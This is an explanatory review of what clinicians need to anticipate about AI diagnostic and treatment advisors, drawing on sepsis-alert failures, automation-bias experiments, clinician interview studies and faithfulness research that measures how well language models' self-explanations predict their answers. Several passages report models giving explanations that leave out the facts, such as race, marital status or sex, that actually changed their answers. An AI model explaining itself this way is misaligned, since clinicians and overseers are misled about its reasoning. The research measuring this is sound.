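# What a clinician needs to anticipate about an AI advisor before relying on it

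## What it means to anticipate an AI advisor

An AI advisor is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment recommendation for a particular patient. The clinician decides whether to accept the advice, so its value depends partly on how often the advisor is right and partly on how well the clinician can tell when it is wrong. Over some weeks of working with an advisor, a clinician sees it handle a number of patients and forms expectations about how it will handle others. Researchers, developers and regulators disagree about what those expectations should be based on.

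### A risk score and a chatbot

The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the hospital record software sold by the American company Epic, scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. It calculates the score from a set list of facts in the patient's record, and the same facts always produce the same score, but this consistency did not make its failures visible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model before any independent evaluation. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard to notice how often the model is wrong.

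With a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT, the clinician instead types in whatever seems relevant and gets back prose, often with reasons. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* describes one typical use, entering a brief history on a phone to confirm that a management plan is sound. Because there is no set list of inputs, two doctors describing the same patient may leave out different things.

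By late 2026, AI tools that answer in prose were in common use among clinicians. The largest study of actual use, published in *JAMA* in October, covered OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions, especially about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9 percent of queries, and diagnosis for 13.9 percent. Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 percent of questions lay outside the clinician's own field, as Nonalgorithmic's blog essay on the study, *When the answer will be there* (2026), points out. Clinicians are least able to spot a bad answer to these questions. The study, three of whose authors work for OpenEvidence, did not examine whether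 the answers were right. Most published tests don't establish how accurate such tools are in everyday practice either, because evaluators have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions, as Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*.

Only some of this use is advice about a particular patient. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians early in 2026. Of those who answered the question on current uses, 39 percent had AI summaries of research and standards of care in their practice, and only 17 percent had AI help with diagnosis. The two uses overlap, though, since a doctor who asks for the standard of care usually has a patient in mind. In Britain, *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*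 reports that 114 of 173 respondents used language models and just 4 used AI decision-support systems. Such surveys probably undercount fixed scores, which run in the background without anyone choosing to consult them.

### Two patients who differ only in age

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an experiment on language models with an example in which a model assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age, and the model gives different answers for them.

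The same paper describes a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that does not look like angina. His resting ECG, fasting blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure are normal, exercise does not bring on angina, and the ST segment of his ECG trace is flat. Suppose the advisor answers "no heart disease" for him and "heart disease" for a man between 60 and 70 with the same findings. The older man is a patient variant of the younger one, meaning a patient who differs in one or a few clinical facts from one already seen.

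The switch need not be a mistake. Heart disease becomes more common with age, and an advisor that must answer yes or no has to change its answer somewhere. But a doctor who has seen only the first answer can't tell whether the advisor will give the same one for the second man. She might need to know that the advisor gives age a lot of weight, and roughly the age at which its answer changes when everything else looks reassuring. She might instead need to know that it does badly on men over sixty, whichever way it answers. Or she might not need to anticipate anything, as long as she has a good way to test the answer once she gets it.

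### Predicting the output, predicting error, and verifying

Each of those expectations belongs to a separate task, and a clinician can manage any one of them while failing at the others.

Predicting the output means saying what the advisor will answer for a patient before seeing the answer. Researchers call this simulation. Suppose a doctor has learned that the advisor tends to answer "heart disease" for men over sixty with a flat ST segment. She may correctly predict that answer for one of these men, but she still doesn't know whether his arteries are diseased, so she can't tell whether the answer is right.

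Predicting error means knowing where the advisor is likely to be wrong. Suppose a doctor has seen test results for 100 patients, on whom the advisor made 20 errors, 15 of them among the 30 men over sixty. She now has good reason to set its advice aside for another man over sixty, even if she can't guess what the advice will be. (On a yes-or-no question, she could work out the advice if she knew both the true diagnosis and that the advisor would miss it, but then she wouldn't need to ask.) She also knows only how often the advisor is wrong for the group, so if she ignores it for all 30 men, she avoids 15 wrong recommendations but loses 15 right ones.

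Verifying means checking an answer after it has arrived. A doctor with no idea what the advisor would say, or how often it errs on such men, can still send the older man for a scan of his coronary arteries and learn a good deal about whether the advice was right. But the doctor is then relying on the scan, and if every answer needs one, the advisor has saved no effort. Verification is useful when it takes less effort than doing without the advisor. Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. An endoscopist can look at the spot the software has marked, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The review acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis. Answers with references also need checking. According to the French-language post *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial published with the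 *JAMA* study cautions that a cited source may have been misread or may not apply to the patient.

Experiments outside medicine confirm that doing well at one of these tasks doesn't mean doing well at another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 lay people estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Within each experiment, all participants who had the model saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, which had either two or eight features. If *m* is the model's prediction, *u_m* the participant's guess at that prediction, and *u_a* the participant's own estimate of the price, then the gap |*m* − *u_m*| measures how well people simulate the model, and |*m* − *u_a*| measures how closely they follow it.

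People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output most accurately. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The last test case was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced too high because its formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not. In a later experiment, a line of text pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated that difference, so seeing the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. Crowd workers pricing apartments have little in common with cardiologists, so the study can't show how large the effect would be among clinicians, but it does refute the assumption that anyone who can predict a system can also catch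 its mistakes.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a similar mismatch. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's verdict on their fat content. The AI explained its verdict by showing either similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People who only predicted the AI's verdict trusted and preferred the similar meals. People who judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help preferred the ingredient lists, although they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals. A developer who tested explanations only by having people predict the AI's verdicts, or by asking users what they liked, could easily have picked the wrong one.

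### Mental models and reliance

A user's mental model of a system is her picture of what it will do and where it fails. Researchers sometimes use the term for only one of these. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) defines a simple mental model as a function *m*: *x* → {*T*, *F*}, which marks each input *x* as one the user does or does not trust the AI to get right. This definition covers errors but leaves out the content of the answer. Studies of simulation test whether users can predict the answer, but not whether they can tell when it will be wrong. When a paper reports that explanations "improved users' mental models", it is worth checking which of the two the researchers measured.

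Knowing how an AI fails can help people decide when to use it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted faults in the AI players of a combat game. One AI player, for instance, stopped attacking if an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant while it had an odd number of Marines. Participants who worked out a fault were better at choosing when to switch the AI on. They could also lure enemies out of the quadrant to avoid triggering the fault. Real advisors seldom fail by such a simple rule, and a doctor cannot change her patient's age to avoid a fault, but she can choose when to consult the advisor.

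The aim of anticipating an AI advisor is appropriate reliance, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice, which also harms patients. If the older man does have heart disease and his doctor dismisses the answer because the younger man's tests looked the same, she has under-relied.

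Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Sánchez describes an experiment on each. In the first, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. In the second, ten British screening readers reviewed examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a clinic would encounter, so they show that specialists are prone to the bias but not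 how much harm it does in practice.

Clinicians may protect themselves from an AI's mistakes by making their own diagnosis before consulting it. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with general-practice trainees in Germany, who said they usually worked in this order and used a language model for a second opinion. The apartment experiments give some support for this habit, because people who could see the formula corrected its mistakes better when they had first committed to their own estimate.

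### Faithful explanations, and three things called explanation

Many advisors explain their answers, and an explanation can help a clinician predict the advisor's other answers if it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually drove the answer. An explanation can sound plausible to a reader who knows medicine without being faithful. Suppose the advisor justifies "no heart disease" for the younger man by citing his normal ECG and the absence of exercise-induced angina. A cardiologist would find this plausible, but the older man has the same ECG and exercise results and gets the opposite answer, so the explanation left out the fact that decided the answer. Mayne and colleagues base their test on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

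They also give an example of failure from outside medicine. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, though anyone relying on the principle it had cited would have predicted that it would drive on again.

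An advisor's explanation can be faithful even when its conclusion is wrong. For example, the advisor might truthfully give the older man's age as its reason and be wrong about his heart.

The word "explanation" also covers things that have little in common. In a self-explanation, an AI model gives reasons in words for its own answer. The model generates those words much as it generates the answer, and nothing in the procedure forces the two to agree. A heatmap is a coloured overlay that software computes from the model afterwards. It shows which parts of an image most influenced the model, but not what the model found there. Some models, such as the two-feature price formula, are simple enough to read directly. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent how the prediction was made, though it can still distract the reader from a bad prediction.

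Evidence about one of these is often used to criticize another. Citing a 2021 critique, Sánchez says that explanations computed after a prediction can shift with small changes in the input, and that different methods can contradict each other. Sánchez applies both points to heatmaps and worded rationales together. Written reasons may well have the same faults, but that needs testing on language models, and the critique is older than the chatbots doctors now use. The apartment experiments used a visible formula, so they also don't show whether a paragraph of reasons would make a doctor more or less alert to a wrong diagnosis.

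### Where the disagreement lies

Some think clinicians should rely on the advisor's explanations, because a stated reason, such as the patient's age, also applies to patients on whom the advisor has not been tested. Others prefer the advisor's track record on past or test patients, ideally broken down by kind of patient, because it shows actual errors and does not depend on the advisor's account of itself. Still others think that predictions from either source are not safe enough to act on, and that the clinician should check each recommendation on its merits before following it.

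They disagree on three questions of fact: whether the reasons an advisor states are the ones that would change its answer, whether explanations or records help clinicians reject wrong advice, and whether a record still holds for patients it did not cover and for the next version of the software.

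## What clinicians ask to know before they rely on a tool

Researchers have asked clinicians what they would want to know about an AI advisor before relying on it. Clinicians ask for explanations, test results and ways of checking the advice, which gives some support to each of the three views. Their answers also depend on the tool, the job and when researchers ask.

### The main studies

Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples) before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasoning behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know from the start what the tool was good and bad at, what medical point of view it reflected and what its developers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

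Ten doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto put more weight on information about the individual patient. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked the six in intensive care to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the four in emergency medicine to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who looked generally well. The doctors repeatedly said they would need to know which of the patient's measurements had driven the result.

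These answers may conflict less than they seem to. The pathologists were meeting a new tool, while the Toronto doctors were imagining a surprising alarm, and surprise makes people ask why. The Toronto interviewers also asked directly whether seeing the most influential measurements would help, which is an easy question to say yes to.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four sepsis patients from hospital records. For three of the patients, they received recommendations from a model called the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done.

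Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, surveyed 23 health professionals about CORONET, an online tool that recommends whether to admit a cancer patient with COVID-19 to hospital. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians about how doctors check each other's suggestions.

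These five studies included fewer than a hundred people in total, and the Toronto doctors already knew about machine-learning tools. The studies are better evidence of what clinicians ask for than of how common those requests are.

### Six kinds of request

The requests fall into six kinds. Each helps mainly with one or two of the three tasks: predicting the output, predicting error and verifying.

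| Request | Example of a question | Task it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for this patient | Which measurements set off the alarm? | Verifying |
| Known strengths and weaknesses | How well does it grade crushed tissue? | Predicting error |
| Patients and data behind the tool | Who labelled the slides it learned from? | Predicting error |
| How cautious it is | Does it tend to grade cancers too high? | Predicting the output, and the direction of errors |
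| What it cannot see | Does it have the patient's history? | Predicting error, verifying |
| How sure it is | How certain is this alarm? | Predicting error |

The Toronto doctors wanted the tool to give reasons so that they could compare them with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with it, and decide whether to order a test or go back to the bedside. They also wanted something to tell patients and colleagues who asked them to justify a decision, but this has little to do with anticipating what the tool will do. Finally, they expected to see which variables mattered across all patients, which would help more in predicting the tool's output for the next patient.

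An explanation can be clear and still omit what the clinician needs to check the advice. In the sepsis study, one version of the advice came with a chart of the five variables that had contributed most to the model's classification of the patient. One doctor could not see why low blood urea should favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the recommendation. The chart could not have resolved this, because it explained how the model had sorted the patient into one of 750 groups, but not why the model recommended a particular treatment for that group.

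When the doctors in the Cornell study disagree about a patient, they look up relevant research and consider how good each study is and how closely it fits the case. The researchers built a prototype that used the language model GPT-3 to find and summarise such studies. Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors trust by giving advice like a colleague* reports that doctors preferred this evidence to an account of the AI's inner workings. OpenEvidence now offers something similar. Published research can help a doctor verify a recommendation no matter how the software arrived at it. But because the research doesn't explain how the software works, it doesn't help her predict what the software will recommend for the next patient.

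Clinicians come closest to asking for a track record when they ask about a tool's strengths and weaknesses. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, report that pathologists wanted to know how the prostate tool handled the kinds of tissue that they themselves find difficult. The developers could not answer at first, because they had paid experts to label slides by cancer grade and not by these kinds of tissue. They added those labels later, mainly in the hope of improving the model.

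Some of the intensive-care clinicians asked for broader evidence, such as a randomised trial showing that the sepsis model improved care. A good trial result would justify using the tool, but a doctor can't tell from an average benefit which patients the tool fails on. Participants agreed that even strong evidence would not override their judgement of an individual case.

The Toronto doctors said that figures such as sensitivity would matter when they first adopted a tool. After that, they would judge it by whether it kept being right about their own patients, which would give them "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". Experience with the Epic Sepsis Model suggests that a doctor's informal track record of this kind can easily miss a tool's failures.

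Knowing about the data behind a tool helps a clinician judge where it is likely to go wrong, though less directly than test results do. Several pathologists thought it important that specialists in urological cancers, rather than general pathologists, had set the standard for testing the prostate tool. One said that without knowing this they might have been more inclined to ignore the tool. In the sepsis study, some clinicians dismissed advice because they thought the model reflected the habits of doctors less skilled than themselves. They were partly mistaken, because although the model learned from ordinary doctors' decisions, its developers had designed it to pick the treatment with the best estimated survival, which may not be the most common one.

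Clinicians who know how cautious a tool is know which way it will lean in borderline cases and which mistake to look out for. The pathologists worried more about missed tumours than about false alarms, because they could review a spot the tool had marked but might never look at one it had passed over. The developers adjusted the model accordingly. Language models can also lean one way, whether or not anyone intended it. An episode of the Digital Pathology Podcast describes a comparison in which Gemini tended to overcall, GPT tended to undercall, and PathChat, a model built for pathology, was more balanced.

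Eleven of the 24 intensive-care clinicians said they would next gather information at the bedside that the sepsis model did not have. They might raise the patient's legs or use ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. A doctor who knows what information the model lacks can tell when to be wary and what to check.

Developers don't always volunteer this information. When Cai and colleagues asked an engineer on another project what went into a model, the answer was "images and metadata". They then asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive, and got a much more useful answer, including that the model had not learned from the course of a disease over time. This question has no fixed answer for a chatbot, because the missing information includes whatever the doctor left out of her message.

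Of the 23 professionals in the CORONET survey, 22 wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, and 20 wanted to know which features had contributed to it. The difference is too small to show that they valued one more than the other. The Toronto doctors suggested that a tool could stay silent unless it was very certain, which would spare them some of the alarms they already receive. A certainty score helps clinicians predict errors only if the tool is wrong more often when the score is low. Such a score may be hard to get from language models, which did poorly at expressing uncertainty about ambiguous cases in the comparison described on the podcast.

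### Specialty, time pressure and experience

Doctors with little time want less information, and want it to be relevant to what they do next. The Toronto doctors thought seeing similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, but not in intensive care or an emergency department. Emergency doctors mainly wanted a tool to direct their attention to the right patient, and a few important features would be enough for that.

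Tonekaboni and colleagues add that there is no point in highlighting a patient's age, even if it strongly affected the model's output, when the doctor would take the same next step at any age. This is sensible advice for designing an alarm, but a doctor trying to anticipate what an advisor will recommend for an older man with the same test results needs to know about the effect of age. An explanation shortened to help with one decision may therefore leave out information that would help her predict the advisor's next answer.

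Clinicians can follow part of a treatment recommendation, so they also need to know which parts are well supported. Half of the participants in the sepsis study followed only part of the advice at least some of the time. For instance, they gave the fluid but not the vasopressor, or delayed one of the two for a couple of hours. The chart of contributing variables did not help them judge which part was well supported. Another version ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each in the past. Some participants found this reassuring, but three worried that it would steer novices towards common errors.

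The evidence on experience is mixed. In the CORONET survey, people who knew less about managing COVID-19 tended to find the tool more helpful (a correlation of −0.48). Sivaraman and colleagues did not see this pattern. Only two of their participants accepted some part of every recommendation, and both were attending physicians, the most senior group. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of kidney specialists and obstetricians, nine senior clinicians rated their trust in the tool at 5.37 out of 7 on average, and seven junior ones at 4.94. With groups this small, a few individuals could account for any of these results.

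### Why a request is weak evidence of a need

Clinicians may ask for information and like having it, yet not make better decisions with it. The CORONET study measured both what information clinicians wanted and what they decided. Each participant decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw the tool's recommendation and a score. For the other five, they also saw a chart of the contributing features and a plot showing how the patient compared with earlier patients.

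Most participants had said they wanted explanations, and 18 of the 23 found the chart of features easy to interpret. Yet the explanations did not significantly change their trust, their satisfaction or their sense of how the tool reached its recommendations. Thirteen said they understood no better than before when and why the tool went wrong, and 17 percent said they understood this less well.

Wysocki and colleagues also included two patients whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home. Both needed admission because of complications of cancer treatment, which CORONET does not take into account. Fifteen of the 23 participants discharged the first patient, for whom they saw only the score, and 11 discharged the second, for whom they also saw the explanation. The patients were different and everyone saw them in the same order, so the explanation may not be why fewer participants discharged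 the second. Still, nearly half followed bad advice even with the information they had asked for. A chart of the features a model used cannot show an emergency that the model does not take into account, so for these two patients it would have been more useful to know what the tool leaves out.

The sepsis study found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. Participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of variables than when it came as text alone, but they chose the recommended treatment about 42 percent of the time regardless of how the researchers presented the advice. Nobody knows the right treatment for these patients, so the study can't show whether following the advice more often would have been better. In the study of kidney specialists and obstetricians, the AI made clinicians significantly more confident but not significantly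 more accurate. Its features reinforced their trust by letting them confirm that its reasoning fitted known disease mechanisms, but a wrong recommendation can also have a plausible explanation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading software. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of the software, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used example cases or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers consider the evidence as a whole methodologically fragile.

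The form of the information clinicians receive may matter as much as its content. The pathologists had asked about the prostate tool's strengths and weaknesses, but standard performance figures did not help them, partly because they didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of cases. So the developers compared the model with general pathologists and turned the result into a rule. A pathologist torn between the lowest grade of cancer and the next one up should consider the AI's answer carefully if it chose the lowest, since pathologists tended to grade such cancers too high.

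Seventeen pathologists gave feedback after using the tool for several weeks, and nine of them mentioned the rule. With the AI's help, those nine graded 78 percent of cases correctly, compared with 72 percent for the other eight. Without the AI, the figures were 71 and 69 percent, so the nine were probably not much better at grading to begin with. But they may have paid more attention to the AI in general, and the researchers made the comparison only after the study was over.

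## The case for the advisor's own explanations

No track record can cover every patient. The heart disease data that Mayne and colleagues used describe each patient by 13 features. Even if every feature had only two possible values, there would be 2¹³ = 8,192 kinds of patient, and a test on 1,000 patients would miss at least 87 percent of those kinds. Testers can instead pool patients into groups, such as men over sixty, but someone has to choose the groups, and a fault that depends on some other feature may not show up in any of them. With a chatbot, there is no fixed list of features to group by.

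An advisor's explanation can help a doctor anticipate its answers for kinds of patients it hasn't been tested on. Suppose the advisor answers "no heart disease" for the man in his forties and explains that a flat ST segment counts for little at his age but would count for a lot after sixty. The doctor can then form an expectation about how the advisor will assess any man over sixty with a flat ST segment. To form the same expectation from the advisor's past answers, the doctor would need results for many such men.

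Doctors already learn to predict each other from their explanations. If a consultant explains that she is withholding a drug because the patient's kidneys are failing, a junior doctor has a good idea what she will do for the next patient with failing kidneys, even without having watched her treat many others. A doctor can also ask a language model follow-up questions about its reasons, such as how much age matters. Mayne and colleagues list this as one advantage of self-explanations over other ways of explaining a model.

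The argument works only if the explanation contains information about how the advisor will answer other cases and the doctor can extract it. An explanation can easily contain that information in a form nobody can use. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's raw numerical weights, which determine its behavior but are nearly useless to a human trying to predict it.

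### The simulation test

Researchers check whether explanations carry over to other cases with a simulation test. In the form that Mayne and colleagues use, it has five steps:

1. A model answers a question about a case, such as whether the man in his forties has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a variant of the case, such as the man in his sixties with the same findings.
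3. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, sees the original case, the model's answer and the variant, and predicts how the model will answer the variant.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The model answers the variant, and the researchers compare both predictions with its answer.

If predictors anticipate the model's output correctly more often with the explanations than without them, the explanations carry information about the model's behaviour. The score doesn't depend on the correct diagnosis, so the test measures how well predictors anticipate the model's output but not how well they anticipate its errors.

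The variants have to be close enough to the original case for the explanation to apply. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because one weighs two grams and the other one gram. This explanation doesn't cover what the model has learned about dollar bills, so it doesn't help predict whether the model will also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The variants also have to be possible. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after forty.

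### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues say they were the first to run this kind of test on free-form written explanations. In their example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it would answer.

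They scored explanations on two measures. Let *C* be the set of follow-up questions to which an explanation implies an answer, *h*(*x*) the answer that a reader infers for question *x*, and *o*(*x*) the answer that the model actually gives. Then:

precision = share of questions *x* in *C* for which *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*)

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in *C*

An explanation is precise if the expectations it creates about the model's answers are correct, and general if those expectations cover a wide range of questions. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly", but less precise if the model answers that penguins can't fly.

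On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a BLT sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. When the researchers made the models defend the answer they had not chosen, precision fell to 38 percent, so the measure separates good explanations from bad ones.

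Human raters could not make that separation by judging how plausible an explanation was. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01, although the raters agreed with one another reasonably well about plausibility (0.39). These models are long out of date, but the result suggests that doctors may not be able to recognise a useful explanation by how sensible it sounds.

Precision doesn't account for how well readers could have predicted the model's answers without the explanations. Someone who knows that most birds fly might guess the model's answer about sparrows unaided. Explanations with a precision of 80 percent could therefore have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

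### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much the explanation adds. Their normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is the share of a predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor gets the model's answer right for 80 percent of variants without explanations and 86 percent with them. The NSG is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30. With explanations, the predictor makes 14 wrong predictions per 100 variants instead of 20. The reduction of 6 is net, so the explanations might have corrected 6 predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 10 and spoiled 4.

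An NSG of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanations, 0 means that the explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means that they lowered it. Because NSG is relative, it doesn't show how many mistakes remain. A rise from 60 to 72 percent also gives 0.30, but the predictor is still wrong about 28 variants in 100. A doctor deciding how far to rely on her expectations needs to know the accuracy as well.

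### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three of the datasets are medical, date from the late 1980s, and cover heart disease, diabetes in women of Pima heritage, and breast cancer recurrence. The others cover income, bank marketing, staff turnover and the self-driving car dilemmas. Except in the dilemmas, both cases in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features. The medical pairs therefore described real patients, with no impossible combinations of features.

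Five language models acted as predictors. On average, they did better with explanations from each of the 18 models. The improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11 to 37 percent. The table gives results for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Correct predictions without explanation | With explanation | NSG | Explanations with which all five predictors were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
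| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong about nearly one variant in five for the best commercial models. The very smallest models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG. Making models reason longer before answering also had little effect. The experiments date from January 2026 and so don't include the newest models, but they give little reason to expect that more capable advisors will explain themselves much better.

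NSG varied a lot by subject, averaging 42.8 percent on the diabetes data and 6.0 percent on the car dilemmas, where the explanations of six models made predictions significantly worse. The explanations that one small model, Qwen 3 1.7B, gave about breast cancer recurrence had no measurable effect, so good results aren't guaranteed in medicine either. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, had an NSG between 26 and 30 percent on the heart disease, breast cancer and income data combined, whether its instructions described it as an assistant or a specialist.

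The medical tasks were also much simpler than clinical work. Each patient was a short list of categories, such as "normal cholesterol", and the answer was yes or no. No model diagnosed heart disease correctly in more than 61 percent of cases, so a doctor could have used the explanations to become quite good at predicting the models' advice even though it was of little use.

Explanations made the model easier to predict, and they helped more when it had expressed high confidence (a gain of 11.9 points) than low confidence (4.5 points). But its high-confidence answers were correct only 57 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for its rare low-confidence answers.

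In an additional experiment, Mayne and colleagues let the variants differ from the original case in up to one, three or five features, and found that NSG fell as more features were allowed to differ. Two patients in a clinic usually differ in far more than two respects. This weakens the advantage that explanations were supposed to have over a record, which was that they would also apply to patients nobody has tested. An explanation may still be a fair guide to patients much like the last one, but those are also the patients for whom a doctor could most easily have guessed that the advice would be similar.

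### Explanations that mislead

For between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the variant wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading. The label is a little strong, since some of the predictors may have been wrong before they read anything, but the individual examples bear it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and explained this mainly by her job as a manager. It changed its answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so nobody could have used it to anticipate the change. (The test can't separate the two features, which researchers would have to vary one at a time to find out which of them drove the answer.)

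In the breast cancer data, these failures were 1.83 times as common when the variant differed in whether the patient had received radiotherapy. They were no more common when it differed in the degree of malignancy, which changed the models' answers most. So a doctor can't assume that an advisor explains the findings that most affect its answers especially well or especially badly. She also can't recognize which explanations will mislead her about the next patient, and an average improvement across thousands of pairs does little to reassure her if the failures cluster on a treatment she uses every day. Mayne and colleagues accept that such an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

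Some wrong predictions were unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be perfectly predictable. To see how much this mattered, the researchers put the same questions to two of the models many times and calculated how well an ideal predictor would do if it always knew each model's most likely answer. For Qwen 3 32B, the ideal predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the actual predictors using the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. Because of inconsistency alone, the ideal predictor would mispredict roughly 6 variants in 100 for Qwen and 3 in 100 for Gemma. The actual predictors mispredicted about 19 in 100 for both models, so most of their mistakes had some other cause.

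### Another model's explanation is nearly as useful

Any sensible explanation might help predictors, even one that reveals nothing about the model they are trying to predict. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original case.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
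|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Explanations substituted from other models provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. One of the staff turnover cases illustrates the remainder. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there for less than about two years, while Claude stressed that her salary was low for someone of her age and education. In a variant of the case, the woman had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors correctly anticipated each model's answer to the variant when they read that model's own explanation, and were wrong when they read the other model's. This case supports the argument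 for explanations, but the small difference in the averages shows that having the model's own explanation doesn't often determine whether a prediction is right.

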